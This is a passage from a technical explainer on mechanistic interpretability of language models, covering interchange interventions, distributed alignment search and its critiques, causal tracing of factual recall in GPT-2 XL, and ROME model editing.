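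The largest set covers only 13 of the 69 more specific words in MoNLI. Geiger, Richardson and Potts see this as a sign that the set reflects a coherent area of meaning instead of a random sample. It also suggests that BERT's mechanism is less general than INFER, which should work for any pair of words. They conclude that BERT "at least partially embeds" the algorithm, and they point out that larger sets may exist, for example if BERT stores the relation in different places for different inputs or in only some of the neurons at a location.

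### Sentences with several quantifiers

The 2021 study used a more complicated dataset, Multiply Quantified NLI (MQNLI), whose sentences combine quantifiers, negation, adjectives and adverbs. In one example, the first sentence is "every baker eats no bread", the second is "no angry baker eats no bread", and the correct answer is "contradiction".

The correct answers come from an algorithm based on natural logic, a system for reasoning directly with sentences. The algorithm compares the two sentences word by word, then combines the results into relations between longer and longer phrases, following a tree structure. Geiger and colleagues chose the hardest version of the task, in which the training data contain just enough information to work out the test answers. BERT got 88.5% of the test examples right and a BiLSTM 46.3%, although both scored above 99% on the training data. The best earlier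 result, 80.2%, came from a network built with the same tree structure.

BERT's training data included whole sentences and every pair of corresponding phrases, each labeled with its correct relation. Without the phrase pairs, BERT's accuracy fell to 54.5%. Training on these pairs taught BERT to identify the relations between phrases presented alone. The swaps tested whether it also computes these relations as intermediate steps, and uses them, when processing complete sentences.

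In an invented example, the base input pairs "every baker eats some fresh bread" with "every baker eats some bread". The first sentence's object is more specific than the second's, so the answer is "entailment". In the source input, the first object is "soup" and the second is "hot soup", so the first is more general. If a location stores the relation between the objects, copying its activation from the source should change the model's answer for the base input to "neutral", since eating some bread does not imply eating fresh bread.

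The researchers tested 14 such intermediate relations separately. They sampled 1,000 examples that the network answered correctly, which gave 1 million ordered pairs for each relation and location. As before, they linked two examples if the swaps succeeded in both directions, then looked for the largest set in which every two examples were linked. The set had to include at least one swap that should change the answer.

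For almost every relation, they found a set in BERT that contained a significant share of the 1,000 examples, while the set in the BiLSTM was much smaller. For the relation between the objects, the best location was the vector at layer 4 above the object's adjective in the first sentence. BERT appears to gather information about both objects there and use it in later layers. These results support the hypothesis that BERT does better than the BiLSTM because it follows something like the steps of natural logic, although two models are too few to establish the cause.

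### Where probes and swaps disagree

Geiger and colleagues also trained probes on 12,800 examples to predict the same relations. For the relation between the objects, the probes succeeded at nearly all the locations tested, while swaps succeeded at only a few. Measuring the probes by selectivity instead of accuracy gave broadly the same result.

Selectivity did not help for quantifiers. There were only four to combine, so a probe could easily memorise the control task's random labels, which left selectivity close to zero.

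However, a swap can fail even when the location is relevant. Suppose BERT stores *lexrel* at the exchanged word in both sentences and uses both copies. Replacing one leaves the other in place, so the answer may not change. A location might also store *lexrel* together with the identity of the word. The swap would then bring "dogs" into a sentence about trees, and later layers might respond to the mismatch. Swapping single locations is a good way to find a variable that the network stores in one place and separately from other information, but it can miss variables stored in other ways.

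### Success on part of the data

An algorithm that matches a network on 98 of 2,678 examples is hard to interpret. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) objects more generally that causal abstraction requires strict equivalence, which makes partial or imperfect explanations difficult to reason about.

The size of the largest consistent set can make a good hypothesis look weak, because a few scattered failures are enough to break up a large set. If a tenth of the links were missing at random from a graph of 1,000 examples, 90% of the pairs would still behave as predicted, but the largest set would have only about 70 members.

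However, choosing the set after seeing the results favours the hypothesis. The algorithm's predictions are correct throughout the set because the researchers left out every example that would have contradicted them. To show that BERT follows INFER for a certain kind of sentence, they would have to describe that kind in advance and test it on new examples. The largest MoNLI set is concentrated on 13 words, which could be a starting point for such a description, but neither study takes this step. Both studies also favour the hypothesis in their choice of location, because they report the best of many candidates without checking it on separate data.

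The BiLSTM results provide a partial answer. The researchers ran the same search for the largest set in both networks and found much smaller sets in the BiLSTM, so the procedure does not find large sets in every network. They also reported how often swaps at individual locations in BERT succeeded when the answer was supposed to change. A location with no influence would score zero on this measure.

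*Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) avoids choosing a subset by counting all the swaps:

interchange intervention accuracy = swaps with the predicted output / all swaps.

The result has to be compared with a baseline. For INFER, a location with no influence would score 50%, because half of all pairs have matching relations and should keep their answer. Compared with this baseline, the measure can show partial success, and *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) treats it as a special case of approximate abstraction.

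The same 2021 paper proposes training a network to pass the test. Its example is a small network that computes logical "and", outputting 1 only if both inputs are 1. The network got every answer right but failed some of the swaps. After one training update based on swaps, its interchange intervention accuracy was 1. Such training can produce networks that follow a known algorithm, but it does not reveal which algorithm a network would learn from ordinary training.

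### Other algorithms that pass the same test

Even perfect success does not show that the network follows only the proposed algorithm. In the MQNLI experiments, Geiger and colleagues tested each relation with a simplified version of natural logic that computes that one relation and then goes directly to the answer. The version for the relation between the objects, for instance, did not specify whether the next step was to combine it with the verb, as the tree requires. A network that computed this relation and did everything else in a single step would also pass.

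Testing the 14 relations one at a time therefore gives evidence for parts of the tree, but not for the order in which BERT combines them. One way to test the order would be to copy the relation between the objects from a source input and check whether the location for the whole verb phrase changes as the tree predicts.

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, examined the problem in networks small enough to check every possibility. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. XOR can be built from simpler logical operations in several ways. An algorithm can check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1, or it can check separately for "first but not second" and "second but not first". The researchers tried to match the variables of two candidate algorithms to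 every subset of neurons. Both algorithms reached an interchange intervention accuracy of 1, each at several locations in the network.

The same algorithm can be found at several locations without contradiction, because a network may compute a value in one layer and copy it to the next, and swaps at both layers should then succeed. Two different algorithms that both pass perfectly are harder to explain, because each is supposed to describe the steps by which the network reaches its answer. Networks this small may not be typical of language models, but a larger network has far more groups of neurons in which an algorithm could appear to fit.

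Méloux and colleagues discuss several responses. A researcher who only wants to predict or control a network's behaviour may not need a unique explanation, since any algorithm that correctly predicts the effects of interventions will do. Someone who wants to know how the network works needs stricter criteria, or several kinds of evidence that support the same algorithm. Swaps can still rule out candidate algorithms. In the addition example, an output of 6 instead of 12 is enough to reject the claim that a particular location stores and uses x + y.

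### What the search leaves out

Rejecting one location does not rule out the algorithm, because the variable may be somewhere else. The 2020 study tested 36 locations but ran the full set of swaps at only one. The 2021 study covered 11 of BERT's 12 layers, but for each relation it considered only the vectors above relevant words and the markers that separate the sentences. Even so, each of the 154 combinations of 14 relations and 11 layers took an average of 1.15 hours to test.

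Both studies also replaced whole vectors. But *lexrel* might occupy only a few of a vector's 768 neurons, or a direction that involves many of them. Copying the whole vector then also transfers everything else it carries. A single vector has 2⁷⁶⁸ possible groups of neurons, too many to test one by one, and infinitely many directions. Geiger and other researchers later used gradient descent to learn alignments instead of searching for them this way.

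## Swapping a direction instead of a whole vector

If a variable occupies only one direction in a vector, swapping the whole vector changes other information too, and swapping a single neuron changes only part of the variable if that direction involves many neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which finds the direction by gradient descent and swaps only the vector's component along it.

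### Rotate, swap and rotate back

Their smallest example is a network that computes logical "and" for two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are each 0 or 1. It has two hidden neurons,

h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂

h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂,

and answers "true" if h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 is above zero. The weights are the cosine and sine of 20°, so the hidden layer is simply the input rotated by 20°.

Suppose we hypothesize that the network stores x₁ and x₂ separately before combining them. With (0, 1) as the base input and (1, 1) as the source input, copying x₁ from the source should change the answer from "false" to "true". Swapping either neuron does not produce this change.

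| Hidden state | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ + h₂ − 1.8 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | −0.34 | 0.94 | −1.20 | False |
| Source | 0.60 | 1.28 | 0.08 | True |
| Base with the source's h₁ | 0.60 | 0.94 | −0.26 | False |
| Base with the source's h₂ | −0.34 | 1.28 | −0.86 | False |

Rotating the hidden state back by 20° gives two new coordinates,

y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂

y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂,

which equal x₁ and x₂. The base now has the coordinates (0, 1) and the source (1, 1). Copying y₁ from the source changes the base's coordinates to (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives the hidden state (0.60, 1.28), and the answer is "true", as predicted. The network did store the two inputs separately, but not in separate neurons.

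For a vector of any size, the swap is

h′ = R⁻¹[(I − P)R h_base + P R h_source].

R is a rotation matrix, P keeps the first k rotated coordinates and sets the others to zero, and I − P does the opposite. If k = 1, the swap changes the vector along a single direction v of length 1:

h′ = h_base + (v · h_source − v · h_base)v.

DAS finds the rotation as follows:

1. Choose a location in the network and a number k.
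2. For many pairs of base and source inputs, calculate the output that the algorithm gives after swapping the variable.
3. Perform the swap in the network with the current R, and measure how far its output is from the algorithm's.
4. Adjust R by gradient descent to reduce this error, leaving the network's own weights unchanged, and repeat.

Interchange intervention training, the 2021 method of training a network to pass the swap test, uses the same kind of error to adjust the network's weights while keeping the location of each variable fixed, rather than the other way around.

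DAS also extends constructive abstraction, which originally assigned each variable its own group of neurons. In DAS, each variable has its own group of rotated coordinates, but the variables may share every neuron. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) gives a formal definition that covers this case.

### Testing whether two pairs match

The main experiment used a task from psychology called hierarchical equality. The network receives four objects and must decide whether the first two and the last two have the same relation, where the relation is either "same" or "different". The answer is "true" for A, A, B, B, where the objects match in both pairs, and for A, B, C, D, where they match in neither, but "false" for A, B, C, C, where they match only in the second. Geiger and colleagues trained a small network with three hidden layers until it made no errors, then asked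 whether it first computes the relation within each pair.

They compared DAS with two methods that use the original neurons. One searched through groups of neighbouring neurons, and the other chose the neurons closest to the rotation that DAS had found. The table gives interchange intervention accuracy in the first hidden layer. Guessing would yield about 50 per cent.

| Hypothesised variables | DAS, best setting | Search over neurons | Neurons closest to DAS |
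|---|---|---|---|
| Relation within each pair | 100 | 60 | 73 |
| Relation within the first pair only | 99 | 64 | 60 |
| Identity of the first object | 52 | 50 | 46 |

With 16 neurons in the layer, DAS reached 88% accuracy using one rotated coordinate per relation, 97% using two and 100% using eight. In the third layer, accuracy was close to chance.

These figures are the best of three runs, on the same pairs that DAS had trained on. *PLOT* (Chang, Datla and Goldfeld, 2026) repeated the task with new networks and separate test pairs, and DAS still averaged 99.7% over ten runs. But changing individual neurons, without rotation, reached 99.3%. The earlier search may have done badly because it considered only neighbouring neurons. The comparison isn't exact, since Chang and colleagues could also scale up each change, which may push a neuron past its value in the source run. Still, their result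 weakens the evidence that this task requires rotated coordinates.

Geiger and colleagues also returned to MoNLI, the dataset in which one word of a sentence becomes more general or more specific. In a BERT model trained on it, they looked for one variable for the relation between the exchanged words and another for the presence of negation. They searched only the vector at the marker that begins the input. At layer 9, with 256 rotated coordinates for each variable, every swap gave the predicted output. With the closest choice of original coordinates, only 51% did. The paper's nine figures for the search over neurons can't be used here, because they are identical to those for the small equality network, probably through a copying error.

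The researchers trained a second rotation inside BERT's 256 coordinates and found that part of them encoded the identity of the first word, with an accuracy of 98%. They concluded that the coordinates hold the two words side by side. Later layers can compute the relation from the words, so copying both words has the same effect as copying their relation. BERT could therefore get a perfect score without having computed the relation yet. In the equality network, the same test reached only 51%, so that network seems to store the relation itself.

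DAS optimises the same score that researchers use to judge it, so Geiger and colleagues also applied it to untrained networks with random weights. It could not raise accuracy above chance in small networks, but it could when the hidden layer was orders of magnitude larger than the 16-number input, because a large random layer has many more directions to choose from.

With DAS, the researcher still has to choose the location and k. *Boundless* DAS, from *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns k by giving each rotated coordinate a weight between 0 and 1 that determines how much of the source value to copy.

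### A swap that opens an unused route

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that a direction can pass the test even if the network does not normally use it. Geiger is also an author of a shorter version with the same title (Makelov, Lange and colleagues, 2024).

Their minimal example, with one sign changed, is a network that takes a number x, computes three hidden values and adds them with different weights:

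h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0·h₁ + 2·h₂ + 1·h₃.

The output is always x, and it comes from the third neuron. The first neuron also holds x but is *disconnected*, because its weight is zero. The second neuron is *dormant*, meaning that it could affect the output but is 0 for every input.

Let x be 1 in the base input and 5 in the source input, so that the hidden states are (1, 0, 1) and (5, 0, 5). Now swap along v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which lies halfway between the first and second neurons. The two states differ by 4/√2 in this direction, so the swap adds

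(4/√2) · (1, 1, 0)/√2 = (2, 2, 0)

to the base. The new state is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 0·3 + 2·2 + 1·1 = 5. This is exactly what a swap of x should produce, although the third neuron still holds the base value of 1. The difference between the inputs came from the disconnected neuron, and the effect on the output came from the dormant one.

Swapping both of these neurons completely gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1. So swapping along one direction can change the output even when swapping everything at that location does not.

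This can happen in many places in a transformer. The feed-forward network in each layer expands its input, typically to four times the size, and then compresses it. In GPT-2 small, it has 3,072 hidden neurons and an output of 768 numbers, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its hidden activity have no effect on the output. The feed-forward networks between two attention heads also read the vector that carries information from one head to the other, so their hidden neurons will often reflect that information even if they contribute nothing to the task. These networks can usually produce an output in any direction, so some change to their hidden neurons will imitate the signal between the heads.

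### The illusion in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for such a case in indirect object identification, the task in which GPT-2 small must supply the name that has occurred only once. Attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second, and heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to copy the other name. The researchers swapped activations between prompts that differed only in the order of the first two names. They used DAS to find one direction among the hidden neurons of layer 8's feed-forward network, which earlier research had found to matter little for the task. They found a second direction after layer 8 in the residual stream, the running vector to which every component adds its output.

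The table's middle column shows how far each swap reduced the model's preference for the right name over the wrong one. A value above 100% means the preference reversed on average. The last column shows how often the swap changed the model's choice from the right name to the wrong one.

| What the swap replaced | Reduction in preference (%) | Choices reversed (%) |
|---|---|---|
| All hidden neurons of the feed-forward network | −8.0 | 0.0 |
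| DAS direction in those neurons | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6 | 54.8 |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7 | 74.8 |
| Same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5 | 63.1 |

The direction in the feed-forward network behaves as the toy example predicts. Swapping along it has a considerable effect, while swapping all the neurons has almost none. Removing the part of the direction that cannot influence the output eliminates most of the effect. The researchers also replaced the feed-forward network's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This is good evidence that such a direction need not reflect anything the model has learned.

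The direction in the residual stream passes the same checks. Swapping it also works better than replacing the whole vector, as one would hope from a method that isolates a single variable.

A second experiment used GPT-2 XL and 40 pairs of facts, such as the locations of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum. For each pair, DAS found a direction in a feed-forward network, and swapping along it made the model give the other fact's answer. The effect again depended on the disconnected part, and replacing all the hidden neurons did almost nothing.

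### Whether it is an illusion

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, accepted the mathematics but rejected the word "illusion". They first showed that the check in the table would classify even the correct direction as an illusion. The toy network's third neuron does carry x, and its direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing the part that cannot affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and a swap along that direction gives 1.8 instead of 5.

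That calculation assumes the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. Wu and colleagues report that the original code stretches it back to length 1. With stretching, the swap gives 5 for the correct direction, which therefore passes, but it also gives 5 for the illusory direction. Without stretching, the illusory direction gives 2.6, more than the correct one. Neither version of the check can identify the right direction in this network, partly because the network has only one output, so every direction has the same useful part apart from its length. The check is more informative in GPT-2's feed-forward networks, which have 768 outputs.

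The second argument is about what counts as part of the network's computation. In the toy network, a swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 raises the output by 4, while a swap along (1, −1, 0)/√2 lowers it by 4. Wu and colleagues compare this to writing x as x − x + x, where the first two neurons contain two copies of x whose effects cancel, and DAS has found one of them. Makelov and colleagues accept that this is possible in principle but find it implausible for real models, since nearly every feed-forward network between two communicating heads would have to contain such a pair. Their objection is persuasive if the aim is to explain how the model normally computes its answer, but the route a swap uses matters less to someone who only wants to control the output.

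Wu and colleagues also thought the experimental evidence was weak. GPT-2 picks the right name in over 90% of prompts, and a direction that reverses only 4.2% of its choices would normally count as a failed search. The preference for the right name can also shrink a lot without changing the model's choice. If that name's probability falls from 0.505 to 0.5025, the preference falls by about 50%, but the model still prefers that name. The experiment with facts fitted each direction to one pair and tested it on the same pair, so the result supports only an algorithm that always returns the source's answer. They recommended training on many examples and testing on others.

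This last criticism is justified, and Makelov and colleagues write in the 2024 version that the effect seems strongest when DAS overfits a small dataset. But the criticism does not apply to the experiment with names, which used separate test data. The two groups also agree on where the name-order signal is. Wu and colleagues repeated that search and obtained 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the feed-forward network. They traced the signal to the layer's attention heads. The two most important heads together scored below 20%, and no single head scored above 0%, so swapping one head at a time would have missed the signal.

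Makelov and colleagues recommend applying DAS to the residual stream. All information from earlier layers must pass through it, so the signal cannot bypass the swap as it does through the third neuron in the toy network. They also advise checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

### Maps that are not rotations

A rotation can only find variables that a network stores along straight directions. Geiger and colleagues noted that DAS would also work with a non-linear transformation if it could be reversed, and *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) defines the method this more general way. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Denis Sutter, Julian Minder and colleagues showed that the test becomes meaningless with no limit on the transformation. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, any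 network can then be matched perfectly to any algorithm for its task.

The proof works because the transformation itself can carry out the algorithm's computation. Suppose every input produces a different activation vector. A flexible enough function can identify the input from the vector, look up the matching value of the algorithm's variable, and write that value into the first coordinate. After a swap, the reverse function can map the altered coordinates back to an activation vector that makes the network produce the output the algorithm predicts. Every swap then succeeds, whatever steps the network normally follows.

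The proof assumes that the possible inputs can be listed one by one, that no two of them produce the same activations in any layer, and that each layer's activations can lead to every possible output. The layers must also have enough neurons to hold the algorithm's variables, and the network must already solve the task. The last condition was unnecessary in practice, since Sutter and colleagues used non-linear maps to reach 100% accuracy on indirect object identification in language models with random weights, which cannot do the task.

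The theorem does not apply to rotations, which cannot look up arbitrary values. A high DAS score is therefore still informative, but interpreting it requires assuming that networks store variables along straight directions. DAS may miss a variable stored another way, and allowing more complicated maps raises the question of how complicated they may be, as it did in the dispute over probes. Tiago Pimentel, who argued in 2020 for using more powerful probes, is one of Sutter's co-authors. In Geiger and colleagues' experiment, DAS could steer even an untrained, random network if the network was large enough, so rotations need controls too.

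### Comparisons on a shared benchmark

Aaron Mueller, Geiger and other researchers released the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark (MIB) in 2025 to compare methods on the same models and tasks. DAS performed best in one of its two parts, which tests how well a method can locate a given variable. Features from sparse autoencoders, which learn without labels to split activations into thousands of components, did no better than ordinary neurons in that part.

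Chang and colleagues ran their own comparison on one of the benchmark's tasks, using Google's Gemma-2-2B. In this task, the model is given a fact, such as that the sky is blue, and must choose "blue" from four lettered options. The hypothesised algorithm first finds the position of the right option and then its letter. If the right answer in the source is the third option, swapping the position should make the model choose the third option in the base, while swapping the letter should make it give the letter from the source. The table shows interchange intervention accuracy on new examples, averaged over five runs. Masking means learning which components to swap, and principal components are the directions in which activations vary most.

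| Method | Position (%) | Letter (%) | Average (%) | Minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking, neurons | 78.8 | 66.1 | 72.5 | 14 |
| Masking, sparse autoencoder features | 71.3 | 79.9 | 75.6 | 15 |
| Masking, principal components | 77.0 | 94.4 | 85.7 | 15 |
| PLOT, principal components | 76.4 | 95.8 | 86.1 | 68 |
| PLOT followed by DAS | 88.1 | 86.9 | 87.5 | 25 |
| DAS at every layer | 92.2 | 87.0 | 89.6 | 510 |

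DAS has the highest average because it is much better at finding the position. Principal components work better for the letter, and finding the directions themselves requires no training on swaps. The ranking measures only whether swaps have the predicted effect, which DAS is trained to produce. It would not reveal a dormant route, although that problem is less likely here because all the swaps were in the residual stream.

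The main disadvantage of DAS is that researchers must train a separate rotation for every layer and every value of k they want to try. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) trains a second transformer to help automate the search. PLOT, short for "progressive localization via optimal transport", avoids gradient descent. It records how a swap at each candidate location changes the network's output over many pairs of inputs, and does the same for each variable in the algorithm. It then pairs variables with locations that have similar effects, using optimal transport, a way of matching two collections that minimizes the total difference between matched items. PLOT starts with whole layers, then searches the best ones for smaller groups of neurons or principal components.

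Using PLOT only to choose the layers for DAS reduced the time from about eight and a half hours to 25 minutes, while average accuracy fell by 2 percentage points. In a small network that adds binary numbers, the same combination matched the full search's 99.1% accuracy in 15 seconds instead of 55. Because this first step swaps whole vectors, it could overlook a layer where several variables are mixed together and only a swap along the right direction would separate them.

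## Causal tracing of factual recall

The methods above test whether a network follows a proposed algorithm. Researchers usually have no such algorithm when they want to find where a language model stores a fact, such as that the Space Needle is in Seattle. Meng, Bau and colleagues returned to mediation analysis in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022) and used it to search every layer and every position in a prompt, a method they called causal tracing.

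### Three runs of one prompt

Language models split text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The name "The Space Needle" becomes "The", "Space", "Need" and "le". To trace the fact, Meng and colleagues run the model three times:

1. **Clean run.** The model processes "The Space Needle is in downtown". The researchers record the vector after every layer at every token, along with the probability of "Seattle".
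2. **Corrupted run.** They add random noise to the embeddings of the subject's tokens before the first layer. The noise follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and a standard deviation three times that of the model's embeddings. Having lost the subject, the model usually gives a wrong answer.
3. **Corrupted run with restoration.** The noise stays, but at one token and one layer the researchers put back the vector from the clean run. The later layers then compute as usual.

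They repeat the third run for each token and layer. If P is the probability of the right answer, the two effects are

TE = P(clean) − P(corrupted)

IE = P(corrupted, one activation restored) − P(corrupted).

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) traces a similar prompt in which noise lowers the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001, a total effect of 0.922. If restoring one vector raised the probability to 0.4 (an invented figure), that vector's indirect effect would be 0.399.

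The noise has to be strong. When Meng and colleagues used noise with the same standard deviation as the embeddings, the total effect was too small for them to distinguish the contributions of individual activations.

### What changed from mediation analysis

Meng and colleagues took the idea of a mediator and the total and indirect effects from Pearl and from Vig and colleagues. They dropped the direct effect, which they found noisy and uninformative, and changed most of the rest.

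| | Vig and colleagues | Meng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Base input | "The nurse said that" | "The Space Needle is in downtown", with noise on the subject |
| Source input | "The man said that" | The same sentence without noise |
| Mediator | A neuron, or a head's attention weights | The whole vector after a layer, or the contributions of several layers |
| Output measure | p(he) / p(she) | p(Seattle) |
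| Size of an effect | Proportional change | Difference |

With the noised sentence as the base input, the indirect effect is still the natural indirect effect (NIE), apart from the division by the starting value. However, the changes affect what a result means.

With noise, researchers don't need to find a matching sentence, so they can trace any fact that the model recalls. But noise measures only the effect of losing the subject, whereas replacing "nurse" with "man" measures the response to a particular difference. The noised embeddings also don't correspond to any real sentence or to a particular wrong answer.

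Vig and colleagues inserted an altered activation into an intact run, while Meng and colleagues restored the correct activation in a damaged one. A large effect in causal tracing therefore shows that restoring an activation is enough to recover some of the correct answer's probability while other activations remain damaged, but not that the model would fail without that activation.

The third change affects which prompts count most. Unlike a proportional measure, a difference of probabilities gives little weight to prompts where the correct answer starts with a tiny probability. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 makes the answer ten times as likely but counts as only 0.009. The average therefore mostly reflects facts for which restoration produces a high probability.

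### The early site and the late site

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, a 48-layer model. The right answer's probability averaged 27.0% in the clean runs and 8.5% in the corrupted ones, and they report an average total effect of 18.6 percentage points.

They also separately restored the contributions of attention and of the feed-forward networks, which papers on factual recall usually call MLPs (multilayer perceptrons). Restoring a single MLP's contribution had almost no effect, so they restored ten neighbouring layers at a time. The table gives the average indirect effects in percentage points.

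| What the researchers restored | Token | Layer | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole vector after one layer | Last of the subject | 15 | 8.7 |
| MLP contributions, ten layers | Last of the subject | Around 17 | 6.6 |
| Attention contributions, ten layers | Last of the subject | – | 1.6 |
| Attention contributions, ten layers | Last of the prompt | Around 32 | 8.0 |

The paper's appendix implies a smaller effect for the whole vector, about 6.5 points, and does not explain the difference.

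The strong effects at the end of the prompt were expected, because the model makes its prediction there. The early site, at the last token of the subject, was a new finding. For the Space Needle, this is the token "le", several tokens before the model produces its answer. MLPs contributed much more at this site than attention did.

The pattern is an average, and Meng and colleagues show exceptions. When GPT-2 XL recalls who makes Windows Media Player, the decisive token is the first one in the name, "Windows". Similarly, the second word of "Mitsubishi Electric" makes little difference when the model recalls where the company is headquartered.

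A further experiment tested whether the effect of the restored vectors depends on the MLPs. The researchers restored the vector at the subject's last token but froze all later MLP contributions at that token to their values from the corrupted run. Vectors in the lowest layers then lost their effect, while vectors in higher layers kept most of it. One would expect this if the MLPs in between turn a representation of the subject into information about it.

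Freezing the MLPs removes their contribution and also adds whatever they computed from the noise. It affects more MLPs when the restored vector is in a lower layer, so some loss there would be likely even if the MLPs had no special role. However, the researchers ran the same test with attention and found no comparable gap between lower and higher layers, which makes a special role for the MLPs more plausible.

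From these results, Meng and colleagues proposed that facts are localised in the middle-layer MLPs at the last token of the subject. In their account, each of these MLPs receives a representation of the subject and adds memorised properties to it. Attention in higher layers then copies the accumulated information to the end of the prompt. They also conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

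### From tracing to editing

Causal tracing examines activations, but a model stores what it has learned in its weights. To connect the two, Meng and colleagues developed ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which rewrites one fact by changing one matrix in one MLP. They treat this matrix W as a memory that converts a key k, representing the subject, into a value v, representing what the model knows about it:

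Wk = v.

To make the model place the Space Needle in Paris, they record the key at the subject's last token and use gradient descent to find a new value v\* that makes the model answer "Paris". They then change W so that this key produces v\*, with as little effect as possible on other keys. They use causal tracing to choose the layer and token for the edit.

Meng et al. tested ROME on CounterFact, a dataset of 21,919 false statements that they built for the purpose. After an edit to GPT-2 XL, the new answer was more probable than the old one in essentially all of 7,500 test cases, and in 96.4% of paraphrased prompts. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the right answer was more probable than the false one 75.4% of the time, down from 78.1% before the edit.

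Edits worked best at the last token of the subject and generalised best at layer 18, close to where the causal traces peaked. Meng and colleagues took this as evidence that they understood where and how GPT-2 XL stores facts.

### Successful edits in the wrong layers

This comparison used averages over many facts. If tracing locates a fact, it should help to choose the layer for editing that fact. Hase and colleagues tested this on 652 facts in GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters. They first noticed that many facts had their strongest traces outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successor MEMIT usually edit the model. Some peaked in layers 1 to 3 and others in layers 16 to 20, yet the edits still worked.

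For each fact and layer, they compared the tracing effect with the success of an edit there, which they measured as

rewrite score = (p_after − p_before) / (1 − p_before),

where p is the probability of the new, false answer. At layer 6, ROME's default for GPT-J, the correlation was −0.13. At most other layers it was close to zero. Across all the layers tested, the choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in rewrite scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

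These percentages are limited evidence because there was little variation for tracing to explain. ROME's average rewrite score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last. Much of the 94.7% probably reflects failure at the last layer.

The conclusion does not depend on ROME's near-perfect scores. Hase and colleagues obtained similar results with other measures of success, including one based on paraphrases, and with GPT-2 XL. They also tried MEMIT and two forms of fine-tuning on several editing tasks, such as erasing or strengthening a fact. In these experiments, the choice of layer explained only 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more for the tracing results to explain, but they added at most 3.2 percentage points.

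One of these tasks was designed to resemble causal tracing: the model was edited to give the correct answer even when noise was added to the subject. Tracing did predict editing success on this task, but it added only about 3 points, and always editing an early-to-middle layer still worked better than choosing the layer by tracing.

The results contradict the assumption that a fact is best edited where its trace is strongest. They also weaken the argument that a successful edit confirms a trace, since an edit can succeed in layers where tracing finds little effect. Hase and colleagues suggest that a change in one layer can override information the model gathers in others, and that many layers could store a fact even if only some happen to.

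Causal tracing could still correctly show where information about the subject is during a run. Hase and colleagues accept that it revealed the role of early-to-middle MLPs at the subject's last token, and that ROME works better at this token than elsewhere. They add that the second finding is also based on averages, so comparing results for individual facts would provide stronger evidence.

### Noise, probabilities and windows of layers

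The traces depend on Meng and colleagues' design choices. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, varied three of them: the noise, the use of probabilities and the restoration of several layers at once.

As an alternative to noise, they replaced the subject with a similar one of equal length, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". They built 145 such prompt pairs from facts in CounterFact and restored MLP contributions at the subject's last token in GPT-2 XL. The effects peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with replacement. The peak was two to five times higher with noise, depending on how many layers they restored together.

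To find out why, Zhang and Nanda studied indirect object identification, the name-completion task, in GPT-2 small, where researchers already knew what many attention heads do. On normal prompts, the heads that copy the right name give it 58% of their attention. When Zhang and Nanda changed the repeated name so that the other name became the right answer, the heads switched to that name. When they added noise instead, the heads gave 26% of their attention to one name and 21% to the other.

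Zhang and Nanda then restored the earlier heads whose output determines which name the copying heads avoid. This fully recovered the model's preference for the right name after a replacement, but only 49% of it after noise. Noise had therefore disrupted more than the information they meant to remove. This evidence comes from a different task and a smaller model, and they do not claim that noise always exaggerates localisation. On some arithmetic problems in GPT-J, replacement produced the sharper peak.

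The choice of output measure affects which token seems to matter. Instead of a probability, researchers can use the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the logit difference is the right answer's logit minus that of a chosen wrong answer. Zhang and Nanda summed the effects over all layers at the subject's last token and divided the result by the sum at the subject's middle tokens.

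| How they corrupted the subject | Ratio, probability | Ratio, logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |
| Another subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |

When noise corrupts the subject and the logit difference measures the effect, the last subject token matters less than the middle ones, contrary to the original claim. Replacing the subject instead makes the last token stand out more on both measures, but the middle layers stand out less. The evidence that the last subject token matters therefore depends less on using noise than the evidence for particular layers does.

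The measures differ because probability is not proportional to score. Suppose a model has only two possible answers. Raising the correct answer's score relative to the other's from −6 to −4 increases its probability from 0.2% to 1.8%, while raising it from −1 to 1 increases the probability from 27% to 73%. The score changes by the same amount in both cases, but the probability increases almost 30 times as much in the second.

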